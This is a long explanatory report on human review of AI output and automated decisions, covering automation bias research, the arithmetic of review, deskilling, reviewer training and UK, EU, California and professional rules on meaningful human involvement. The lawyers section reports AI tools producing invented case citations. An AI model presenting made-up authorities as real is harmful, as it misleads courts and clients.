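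**Monitoring during the run** lets a person stop the agent before a mistake spreads, but she has to understand its actions as quickly as it takes them. A well-chosen display can help. For a task about how flies walk, the lead researcher plotted the left and right front legs, which should move alternately. If they didn't, he could see at a glance that something was wrong. But the plot could miss some errors, such as when the agent moved data between two programming languages that number items differently. Every label could then shift by one video frame while the plot still looked plausible.

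**Steering beforehand** means limiting what the agent can do, for example by restricting its access to files or requiring approval before certain actions. This can prevent harm rather than just detect it, but someone has to spend time anticipating what might go wrong. The laboratory's researchers debated how much of the method to spell out in their instructions. An agent given too little guidance may misunderstand the task, but a person who specifies every step has done much of the work herself.

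Passi and Singh did not measure how long each kind of oversight takes, and their examples come from tests in one laboratory. They recommend that organisations provide dedicated time, training and staff for oversight instead of adding it to a full workload. Steering can also reserve that time for the steps that are hardest to undo. In the benefits office, an agent could collect earnings records and draft letters without waiting for anyone, but it would have to pause before stopping a payment, and an approver would then need her 12 minutes for the review.

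## Competence and attention in reviewing AI output

An approver who has 12 minutes for each file will still miss the stranger's earnings record if she doesn't know what to look for or has stopped paying attention. Reviewing AI output requires competence in the subject, competence with the system and sustained attention, and a person can have any one of these without the others.

A benefits officer with 20 years' experience can tell which kinds of income count against a claim, but may not realise that the software sometimes confuses people who share a name. An engineer from the software provider knows about the name problem but might overlook a rule that exempts the claimant's income. Another approver could know both and still have stopped paying attention by the 25th file. The office can test both kinds of competence before it appoints anyone, for instance by using old files with known mistakes.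 Attention is harder to test, because someone who concentrates well for an hour may not do so through a year of mostly correct recommendations.

### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. *Automation*, Skitka's research report for NASA, distinguishes two errors that result from it. A person makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and an error of commission when she follows a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite evidence against it. The approver who agreed to stop the wrong woman's payment made an error of commission. She would make an error of omission if the system did not flag a file and she overlooked a letter in it saying the claimant had started a job.

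Skitka tested 80 students on a simple flight simulation, in which they kept a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced when and how to respond. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce a needed response six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. Skitka told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

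Students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it, but they made some mistakes that students working alone almost never made. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without the aid missed 0.18. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although checking the gauges or map would have exposed each one.

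Trained professionals make these errors too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked on a standard scale. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its suggestions were all correct in the first ten cases, which served as training, and wrong in 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
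|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it can't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves, so the result doesn't depend on how good the software was in 2023, although better software would expose radiologists to fewer wrong suggestions.

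A more recent eye-tracking study recorded errors of omission. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 39% when the AI had missed the cancer, compared with 71% otherwise. They also looked at the missed cancers less often and for less time. It seems that some of them erred because they had barely looked at the evidence, not because they had weighed it and reached the wrong conclusion.

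Attitudes and effort also affect how often people correct a machine's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions to help them. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions marked as AI-generated when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. The benefits office could reduce the effort by shortening its ten-minute override form, though it could do little about its approvers' views of AI.

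### Why rare errors are hard to catch

An approver who gives each file 12 minutes reviews 30 a day, and at a 5% error rate one or two of them contain a mistake. If the provider cut the error rate to 1%, she would see a mistake about once every three days. Nearly every check confirms the recommendation, so skipping one seems harmless. She also seldom learns of the mistakes she let through, because any appeals come months later and probably go to somebody else.

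In related research of his own, described in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) found that people relied more over time on assistance that gave them direct answers, and that this reliance made them worse at noticing even obvious errors when the assistance later gave wrong guidance. Months of correct output from a system can therefore lead the people who approve it to stop checking.

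Distrusting an aid does not by itself stop people from following its mistakes. Students in Skitka's study estimated on average that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They underestimated the aid but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

The office could add test files with known errors to the queue so that approvers see mistakes more often, as long as approving a test file doesn't stop anybody's payment. This would also show what share of mistakes the approvers catch, which the office needs to know to judge whether their review helps.

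### The arithmetic of review

Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of those errors that approvers catch, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override. If approvers decide every caught case correctly, the error rate after review is

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

The first part of the formula counts the system's mistakes that approvers let through, and the second counts the mistakes approvers add. The table applies the formula to the benefits office's 2,000 recommendations a day, with approvers who catch 60% of errors.

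| System's error rate | Correct outputs overridden | Wrong before review | Let through | Added | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 100 | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| 5% | 4% | 100 | 40 | 76 | 116 |
| 1% | 2% | 20 | 8 | about 40 | about 48 |

In the first row, review removes 22 wrong decisions a day. In the second, the approvers are just as good at catching errors, but they also override 4% of correct recommendations, so the office would make fewer mistakes without them. The two effects cancel when f = eh/(1 − e), which is about 3.2% for this office. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a small rate of mistaken overrides can outweigh a high rate of caught errors.

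Put more simply, review reduces mistakes only if more than half of all overrides are right. Approvers make 98 overrides in the first row and 136 in the second, and 60 are right in each case. An office could estimate this share by having experts redo a random sample of overridden files, and it wouldn't need to know how many errors its approvers miss.

In the last row, the provider has improved the system, and the same review now more than doubles the number of mistakes. In practice, the approvers would probably change too. They might come to trust the system and override it less, which would reduce both the mistakes they add and the mistakes they catch. Either way, an office that justified its review process with last year's error rate should redo the calculation after an upgrade.

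We can apply this to real people using the results of Skitka's experiment. Acting alone, the aid would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. Students using the aid responded correctly to an average of 5.64 of the 12 events where it failed, but to only 83.03 of the 88 where it was right. They therefore gained 5.64 correct responses and lost 4.97, which left their final score at 88.67, only 0.67 above the aid's own. Many of the losses were presumably slips or slow responses in a busy task rather than deliberate overrides, but a benefits approver can make slips too.

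### When the system is more accurate than its reviewers

These calculations support a serious objection to human review. If a system is right more often than the people who check it, their corrections may harm the people review is supposed to protect. In the second row, the approvers overturn correct decisions for 76 claimants each day. Without review, those claimants, or at least public finances, would have been better off.

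Some medical evidence supports this. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. This was not quite a test of review, because the doctors could consult the model but did not receive a finished answer to approve. Still, they gained almost nothing from access to a model that was better at diagnosis than they were. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models are much better, so the objection is probably stronger now. For some narrow tasks, doctors have already stopped checking the output. Sánchez describes a trial with 900 diabetic patients in which software screened for eye disease without a specialist looking at the result, and met the targets the US regulator had agreed in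 advance.

But review does not always make an accurate system worse. Sánchez also reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's results. But it does show that people and software together can do better than people alone, with much less human work, if the combination is carefully designed and measured.

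Sorting files by risk would reduce the benefits office's mistakes as well as its workload. Suppose approvers reviewed only the 250 daily files with shared names, which contain about 80 of the 100 mistakes. If they still caught 60% of errors and wrongly overrode 4% of correct recommendations, they would catch 48 mistakes and add about seven. That would leave 59 wrong decisions a day, compared with 116 when they review every file. The objection is therefore much weaker against checking only the doubtful files than against checking all of them.

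The formula also gives equal weight to all mistakes. Suppose the system's 100 mistakes are all payments wrongly stopped, and the 76 that approvers add are all payments wrongly continued. Review then prevents 60 wrongful stops but adds 76 wrongful payments. It is still worthwhile if a wrongful stop does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a wrongful payment. That seems likely, since a wrongful stop can make a woman lose her flat, while a wrongful payment costs the office some money that it may get back.

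Human decisions also serve purposes other than accuracy. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that deferring to a system is morally troubling because it interferes with the operator's agency and with her duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high. A person can also listen to a claimant, make an exception where the rules permit one, and tell her manager that a rule is producing cruel results. Susienka's argument about bearing the moral weight of a decision also concerns a purpose other than accuracy.

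This reply is reasonable, but only for approvers who exercise judgement. Someone who just clicks through files neither improves accuracy nor gives claimants human consideration, and she may still add mistakes. Accepting the reply also means accepting more wrong decisions, and an office can work out how many. In the second row there are 16 extra a day, and the office should be able to tell those claimants what they got in return.

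### Losing the skill to check

An approver who starts out competent may not stay competent. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that people keep the skill to oversee a system by practising the work the system now does for them. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and loses the ability to sense what a draft has left out. Researchers call such a loss deskilling.

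The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-spotting software in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. They compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with unassisted ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors were experts who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

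Before their centres had the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without it, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days with the software, the rate was 25.3%, also lower than before, but that difference was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

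The software may not have caused the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled between the two periods. The doctors may have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues, who adjusted for patients' age and sex, had no data on how long each examination took. They also note that the centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who saw several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

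If the software did cause the fall, it may have affected attention more than skill. Doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. This matters to an employer because practice can restore a lost skill but may do little to restore the attention of someone who has got used to relying on a machine.

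Other evidence is sparse and mixed. Sánchez cites the Polish study as his evidence for lost skill and concludes that research has not established how large or lasting the harms of relying on AI are. An editorial on a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and others, is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling* and calls its findings reassuring.

Newcomers may be at greater risk than experts. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses the term "never-skilling" for people who fail to develop an ability because AI does the work that would have taught it to them. It also describes "mis-skilling", in which people learn the system's mistakes as if they were knowledge. The benefits office's current approvers may have learned the job by deciding claims themselves, as the Allegheny County call workers did before they had a risk score. Someone hired next year might only ever have agreed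 or disagreed with software. She could pass every course the office offers without learning what a properly investigated claim looks like.

### Training reviewers

Telling people to check is a weak form of training. In a second experiment on the same flight task, Skitka compared three sets of instructions given to 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. One group heard that they could verify the aid's instructions, another heard that they had to, and a third learned what errors of omission and commission are and how to avoid them. For half the participants, the word "verify" also appeared on the screen with every instruction.

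Only the explanation of the errors made a clear difference. Students who received it followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those who were told to verify and 3.84 for those who were told only that they could. The on-screen reminder had no detectable effect. Adding a second crew member didn't either, which should worry any organisation that plans to fix weak review by adding another signature. None of the measures reduced errors of omission, where the aid gives no alert and so leaves even a trained person with nothing to check.

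Newer research on AI also supports telling people specifically how a system fails. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, had people choose job applicants using an imperfect AI-based dashboard. Participants told about possible system errors checked more than a control group. Those who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and the more conscientious participants may have done better anyway. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments with medical decisions and found that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's biases.

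General training in AI may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled doctors who had been trained in AI literacy. The trial doesn't show how untrained doctors would have done, so the training may have helped a little. Spatola recommends training that covers how people make decisions rather than how to operate a tool, and testing whether users can still detect failures after using a system for a long time.

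Experiencing a system's errors seems to work better than being told about them. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who met the system's errors during training relied on it less afterwards. A benefits office could give new approvers files from its own records that the system got wrong, and let them find out what they missed. Including files the system got right would be just as important, because approvers who learn only to be suspicious will override it too often.

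The World Economic Forum article proposes that people regularly work without the system, as pilots have to fly without the autopilot. Each of the office's approvers could decide one file a day from scratch, without seeing the recommendation. If this took them the 15 minutes a clerk needs, it would use about 4% of their six hours. The office would also get a steady sample of independent decisions to compare with the system's.

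### Whether accountability improves checking

Organisations often name an approver because they believe that a person who must answer for a decision will check it more carefully. The evidence for this is less clear than they assume. RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the mammography experiment, reports Dratsch's view that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can help reduce automation bias.

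The most direct support comes from another flight simulation experiment, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000. According to Kupfer and colleagues, it found that responsibility for overall performance or for the accuracy of decisions can reduce automation bias. The type of responsibility matters, because having to account for her speed does not give a benefits approver a reason to open the earnings record.

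In an earlier, less encouraging study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in 1998 that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference to how well they performed. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation did check it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may also be more likely to feel accountable. The pilots may also have had little room for improvement, since their job already makes them answer for the flight.

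The closest thing to a recent replication with AI also found no benefit. Kupfer and colleagues had one group learn about system errors and told another that its members were responsible for the hiring decision. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the second group did not check more than the control group. Telling people they are responsible is a weak form of accountability, though, because it doesn't mean anyone will question them. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered experiment on predicting product demand, varies accountability for an AI tool's errors more directly, but it is due to run until December 2027.

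Lerner and Tetlock's *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) reviewed a large number of experiments on accountability in general and concluded that it can reduce biases, leave them alone or make them worse. Accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain themselves, and don't know what answer their audience wants. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how people reached their decision.

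*Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with staff from advertising agencies, found that accountability can lead people to emphasise information that is acceptable to those they answer to, even over the most accurate information. An approver who knows her manager wants 98% agreement with the system would probably agree with it more often if she were accountable to that manager.

Lerner and Tetlock also distinguish accountability for outcomes, where an approver has to show that her decisions were right, from accountability for process, where she has to show that she reached them properly. Judging by outcomes seems unfair to an approver who did everything right but was unlucky, and it is too lenient on one who approves every file unread and is right 95% of the time. In the experiments Lerner and Tetlock reviewed, process accountability generally led to better thinking. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*,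 a later chapter, accepts that research but points out problems it overlooks. People can follow a process without thinking, as when an approver opens each earnings record so that the log will show she did, but doesn't read it.

In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, people held accountable for the accuracy of their predictions became more accurate than those held accountable for how they reasoned, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters eventually learn what happened, whereas a benefits approver may never hear that she stopped the wrong payment. She has little chance to learn from outcomes unless her office checks them for her.

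The office could combine the two by picking a few of each approver's files at random every week, whether she agreed with the AI or overrode it, and asking her to explain her decisions to a colleague who has investigated the cases independently. She would know in advance that any file might be picked, but not what the colleague had concluded, so she could prepare only by deciding each case as well as she could.

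## How law and professional rules test whether a person decided

A regulator or tribunal cannot see whether an approver made up her own mind, so it has to rely on a written test and on evidence such as her training, her powers and the records she opened. Data protection law in the UK, the EU and California includes such a test because it imposes extra duties when software makes a decision without a person. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of some systems even when a person makes the final decision. Engineers and lawyers have older rules about when they may sign work that someone else, or now a machine, has produced.

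An organisation that passes a data protection test escapes the extra duties, so it has a reason to overstate what its approvers do.

### The UK's new articles

The UK changed its rules on automated decisions on 5 February 2026. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, with Articles 22A to 22D. The old article let organisations leave a significant decision about someone entirely to software in only a few circumstances. Organisations may now generally do so if they tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, contest the result and have a person intervene. Tighter limits apply when a decision uses sensitive data such as health records, as many disability benefit decisions would.

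Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The article does not define "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, tries to do so in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

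- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training and the right qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

She should do this for every person she decides about, before the decision takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Only designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement. The organisation should also keep a record of how the person was involved.

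These criteria are still a draft. The ICO (2026) consulted on them until 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the regulator had indicated it would publish a final version in the summer. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still calls the guidance "forthcoming". Since May 2026 the ICO has also been required to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, but Mondaq does not expect it to take effect until 2027. As of December 2026, then, Articles 22A to 22D bind organisations, but the five criteria are only the regulator's provisional reading of those articles.

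The benefits office would fail the test under that reading. Its approvers may have the authority to change a decision, but in 54 seconds they can't take proper account of the earnings record, the claimant's letters and the system's weaknesses. If the office sorted its files by risk and reviewed only the 250 with shared names, the other 1,750 decisions would be solely automated. It could still make them lawfully, as long as it provided the safeguards and kept within the limits on sensitive data. The 2026 change therefore makes it easier for British organisations to admit that they automate most of their decisions. An office that does so has to give claimants a way to reach a person, but it no longer has to fit within a short list of exceptions.

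One of the ICO's examples requires less of the human reviewer than its criteria do. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement without saying what the manager checked. If she confirmed only that the system had recorded the late arrivals, she would not know whether the clock was faulty or the employee had permission to start later.

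### How employers did on the test

The ICO has also looked at how employers use automated recruitment tools. Most employers told the regulator that the software only supported their decisions, since hiring managers reviewed the scores and selected the candidates. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence indicated that these employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

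In one case study, software rates candidates red, amber or green, and a manager can read everyone's answers. She has been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator concludes that she has rubber-stamped the red candidates' rejections, which are therefore solely automated. She may still have properly decided about a green candidate using the same software.

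This finding matters for organisations that describe their review process in general terms. A manager has the same authority and training for every candidate but does not give them all the same attention, and those she neglects lose the most from a mistake. The employer must then either review every candidate properly or provide the legal safeguards.

Organisations' reports about themselves are poor evidence on this point. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely impact, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. The employers in the recruitment study would presumably also have said that they checked the outputs.

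AI agents make the test harder to apply because they may take many small decisions on the way to a significant one. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports the ICO's position from October 2026, when it asked for evidence on agents, that organisations have to consider the whole sequence and that a person's input at one point is not necessarily enough. Suppose an agent in the benefits office matches the earnings, discards two letters as irrelevant and drafts a decision for an approver to sign. She could study the draft for 12 minutes and still not know about the letters.

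### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU has kept the older rule, Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The article does not say how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated.

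In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities say that human involvement in a decision must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the European Data Protection Board, which brings the authorities together, has endorsed them.

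In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and the lender made the decision. The court held that the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If Article 22 had covered only the lender, the applicant would have had to seek an explanation from the lender, which did not know how the score was made.

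The judgment is a problem for an organisation that assumes adding a human approver after the software is enough to make the decision a human one. If the benefits office were in the EU and its approvers agreed with nearly every recommendation, the recommendation itself could count as the decision. But the court set no numerical threshold for "draws strongly", and people may follow a score closely because it is accurate.

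In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority imposed the largest penalty under Article 22 so far. It fined Uber €824,990,000 for incidents between 2018 and 2022 in which the company's systems deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator that received the original complaint, reports that the finding rests on the "complete absence of human intervention". The decision therefore does not help with borderline cases, because the authority did not have to decide how much intervention would have been enough.

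Uber disputes some of the facts. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that there is no final judicial decision yet.

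In an earlier dispute with its drivers, Uber said that specialist staff in Krakow had examined the signs of fraud before it permanently deactivated the drivers' accounts. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this as human involvement in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, because Uber had not shown that the staff's part was much more than symbolic.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which none of the data protection tests mentions. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

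In 2026 the EU postponed all of these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Until the December 2027 date, a benefits office in the EU has to comply with the GDPR but can't be penalised for ignoring Article 26(2).

Under the GDPR, enough human involvement takes a decision out of Article 22. The AI Act exempts certain listed systems from its high-risk class if they only do preparatory work or don't materially influence a decision, but the European Commission takes the view in its draft guidelines that human involvement does not take a system out of that class. That seems right, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If having an overseer took a system out of the class, a provider could avoid the duty to make oversight effective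 by pointing to the overseer.

The Commission's view also removes much of the reason to exaggerate the human role. Once the duties apply, an EU benefits office will gain nothing under the AI Act by claiming that its approvers decide everything, because it will have to show that they are competent and have real authority whatever it calls the system.

### California's three parts

California's privacy regulator wrote its test into regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act. The state approved them in September 2025, and businesses have to comply with the rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output without human involvement,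 which has three parts. The reviewer must:

1. know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Without such a reviewer, the business has to notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The law applies to private businesses, so a lender would have to comply but a public benefits office would not.

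The second part of California's test is the most useful. An approver who studied everything the system had used could meet the ICO's fifth criterion, read literally, and still miss a newly arrived letter that the system had not used. California requires the reviewer to consider that letter too, if it is relevant. The first part is weaker because a reviewer who knows that a score of 20 is high might claim to know how to interpret it, even if she has never assessed a loan application or learned how the software goes wrong.

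California's rules also cover fewer decisions than earlier drafts would have. Those drafts included technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by supplying a score that the person treats as a key factor, but the regulator dropped that wording. A lender whose staff read each application but rely heavily on a score may therefore be outside California's rules, although in the EU the SCHUFA judgment could bring the same score within Article 22.

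A separate 2026 California law concerns firing decisions made by AI alone. The word "alone" is open to the same dispute as "solely" in Europe, because an employer can have a manager send the dismissal letter and then argue that the AI did not act alone.

### Responsible charge in engineering

Engineers had to decide what a signature means long before AI. In the United States, a licensed engineer takes professional responsibility for plans by sealing them. State licensing laws generally allow this only if the engineer was in responsible charge, meaning that the work was under their direct control and personal supervision. An engineer who lacked that control has a duty not to sign.

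The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) interprets this strictly. It holds that an engineer in responsible charge takes an active part from conception to completion, and either makes the engineering decisions or directs the people who do. An engineer who reviews others' completed drawings but had no part in developing the design does not meet the definition. By that standard, the benefits approvers could not seal any decision, even with 12 minutes for each file, because they first see a case after the system has processed it.

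The society's Board of Ethical Review applied these ideas to AI in Case 24-02, about a fictional Engineer A who uses AI on two jobs for the same client. Engineer A has AI software draft a report on a chemical contaminant, checks the main facts against journal articles and makes only minor changes to the wording. Engineer A also produces plans for groundwater equipment with AI-assisted drafting tools and reviews them only at a high level before sealing them. The client finds that the plans contain misaligned dimensions and leave out safety features required by local regulations. A senior colleague who used to check Engineer A's work has retired.

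The board did not object to the use of AI for either job. It accepted Engineer A's checking of the report but criticised Engineer A for giving the client's private information to the AI software without permission. It also found that Engineer A had acted unethically by sealing the plans without keeping responsible charge. The opinion is advisory, and only a state board can take away a licence. It is useful because it compares two jobs done by one person with the same licence and formal authority. Engineer A could fairly answer for the report's contents after checking them, but sealed the plans without having exercised the degree of control that a seal certifies.

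The opinion does not settle whether an engineer who asks software for a complete design and then checks every line is in responsible charge. If after-the-fact review is not enough, the engineer may not be. One answer is to treat the software as a drafting tool and require the engineer to set the design criteria, make the main choices and use the tool to carry them out. That works for drafting software, but less well for a system that proposes the main choices itself.

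In 2025, North Carolina added the more specific requirement that a licensee who uses AI be able to reproduce the output without it. This demanding test of competence excludes people who learned the job by accepting software's answers, and it discourages experienced engineers from letting their skills lapse. A licensing board could check this ability by asking an engineer to solve the same problem without AI.

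But an engineer's ability to reproduce a design does not show that they checked it. Engineer A might well have been able to draw the plans correctly by hand. The requirement would also be hard to apply outside engineering. A benefits approver can work out from the rules whether a claimant earns too much, but no call worker in Allegheny County could calculate the software's risk score unaided, and the job does not require it.

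### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts have been stricter with lawyers than data protection regulators have been with most other approvers. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, decided in June 2025, the High Court in London considered two cases in which lawyers had relied on authorities that did not exist. In the first, a barrister representing a homeless man against a London council cited five invented cases. In the second, an £89 million claim against a bank, 18 of the 45 citations in a solicitor's filings were to cases that did not exist. The solicitor's client had done the research, using AI among other tools, and the solicitor had not checked it.

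The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check it against authoritative sources before relying on it. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on research somebody else did with AI, as the solicitor had. The court listed sanctions ranging from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. It did not start contempt proceedings, but it referred both lawyers to their regulators.

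The court did not excuse the barrister, who was still in training, but it also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to prevent such cases. It raised questions about who had supervised her, how work had been allocated to her and whether she was competent to do it. A forum should ask similar questions about the benefits approver.

American courts have imposed heavier penalties since. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, in July 2025, a lawyer had added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking them. A federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded him and two colleagues who had put their names to the motions without verifying the citations, removed all three from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not sanction their firm. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23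 case quotations in his opening brief were invented. He had used ChatGPT to improve his drafts and had not read the result before filing it.

This strictness is fair partly because the check is easy. A lawyer can find out in a minute or two whether a case is in a legal database. Lawyers are also trained to look up cases and have the authority to remove a doubtful citation from what they file. It would be a mistake to apply the same rule to an approver who can't verify an output, such as a prediction that a claimant will commit fraud.

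### Which tests name the four conditions

| Test | Status in December 2026 | Knowledge | Authority | Time | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: ICO's draft criteria | Draft, interpreting Article 22A, which is in force | System's limits; data behind the decision | Yes | Review before the effect; no minimum | Training and qualifications |
| EU: guidelines on GDPR Article 22 | In use, not binding on courts | All relevant data | Yes | Not named | Yes |
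| EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | System's capacities and limits | Yes | Not named; "support" might include it | Competence and training |
| California: privacy regulations | Compliance due 1 January 2027 | The output and other relevant information | Yes | Not named | Only in using the output |
| US engineering: responsible charge | In force under state laws | Comes from taking part in the work | Direct control | Involvement throughout; no minimum | Yes; in North Carolina, ability to reproduce AI output |
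| English lawyers: *Ayinde* | In force | Check against authoritative sources | Assumed | Check before relying on it; no minimum | Assumed from the lawyer's training |

The data protection tests and the AI Act all mention authority and some form of knowledge. They are weaker on time, because three of the tests address when the person must be involved, but none sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of cases a day.

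That does not make every workload lawful. A test that requires an approver to consider the relevant data also requires that she have time to look at it. If the benefits office has found that a proper review takes 12 minutes, it will struggle to persuade the ICO that 54 seconds is enough. The ICO considered volume in its recruitment study, where employers could not consistently show how they had stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when many people applied.

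Somebody has to make this argument, and the organisation holds the evidence for it. An organisation that has never timed a proper review is less exposed than one that has, because no document shows how far its approvers fall short. It can produce a training certificate and a policy that permits overrides, which appear to show that approvers had competence and authority. It won't have a similar document about time unless the law requires one.

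Legislators can limit how much work a person reviews in a day. US federal rules allow technicians who examine smear tests for signs of cancer no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, or an average of at least 4.8 minutes a slide at the maximum workload. The laboratory must also set a personal limit for each technician, based on performance, and reassess it at least every six months. The job resembles an approver's, since most slides are normal and a missed abnormality can do serious harm.

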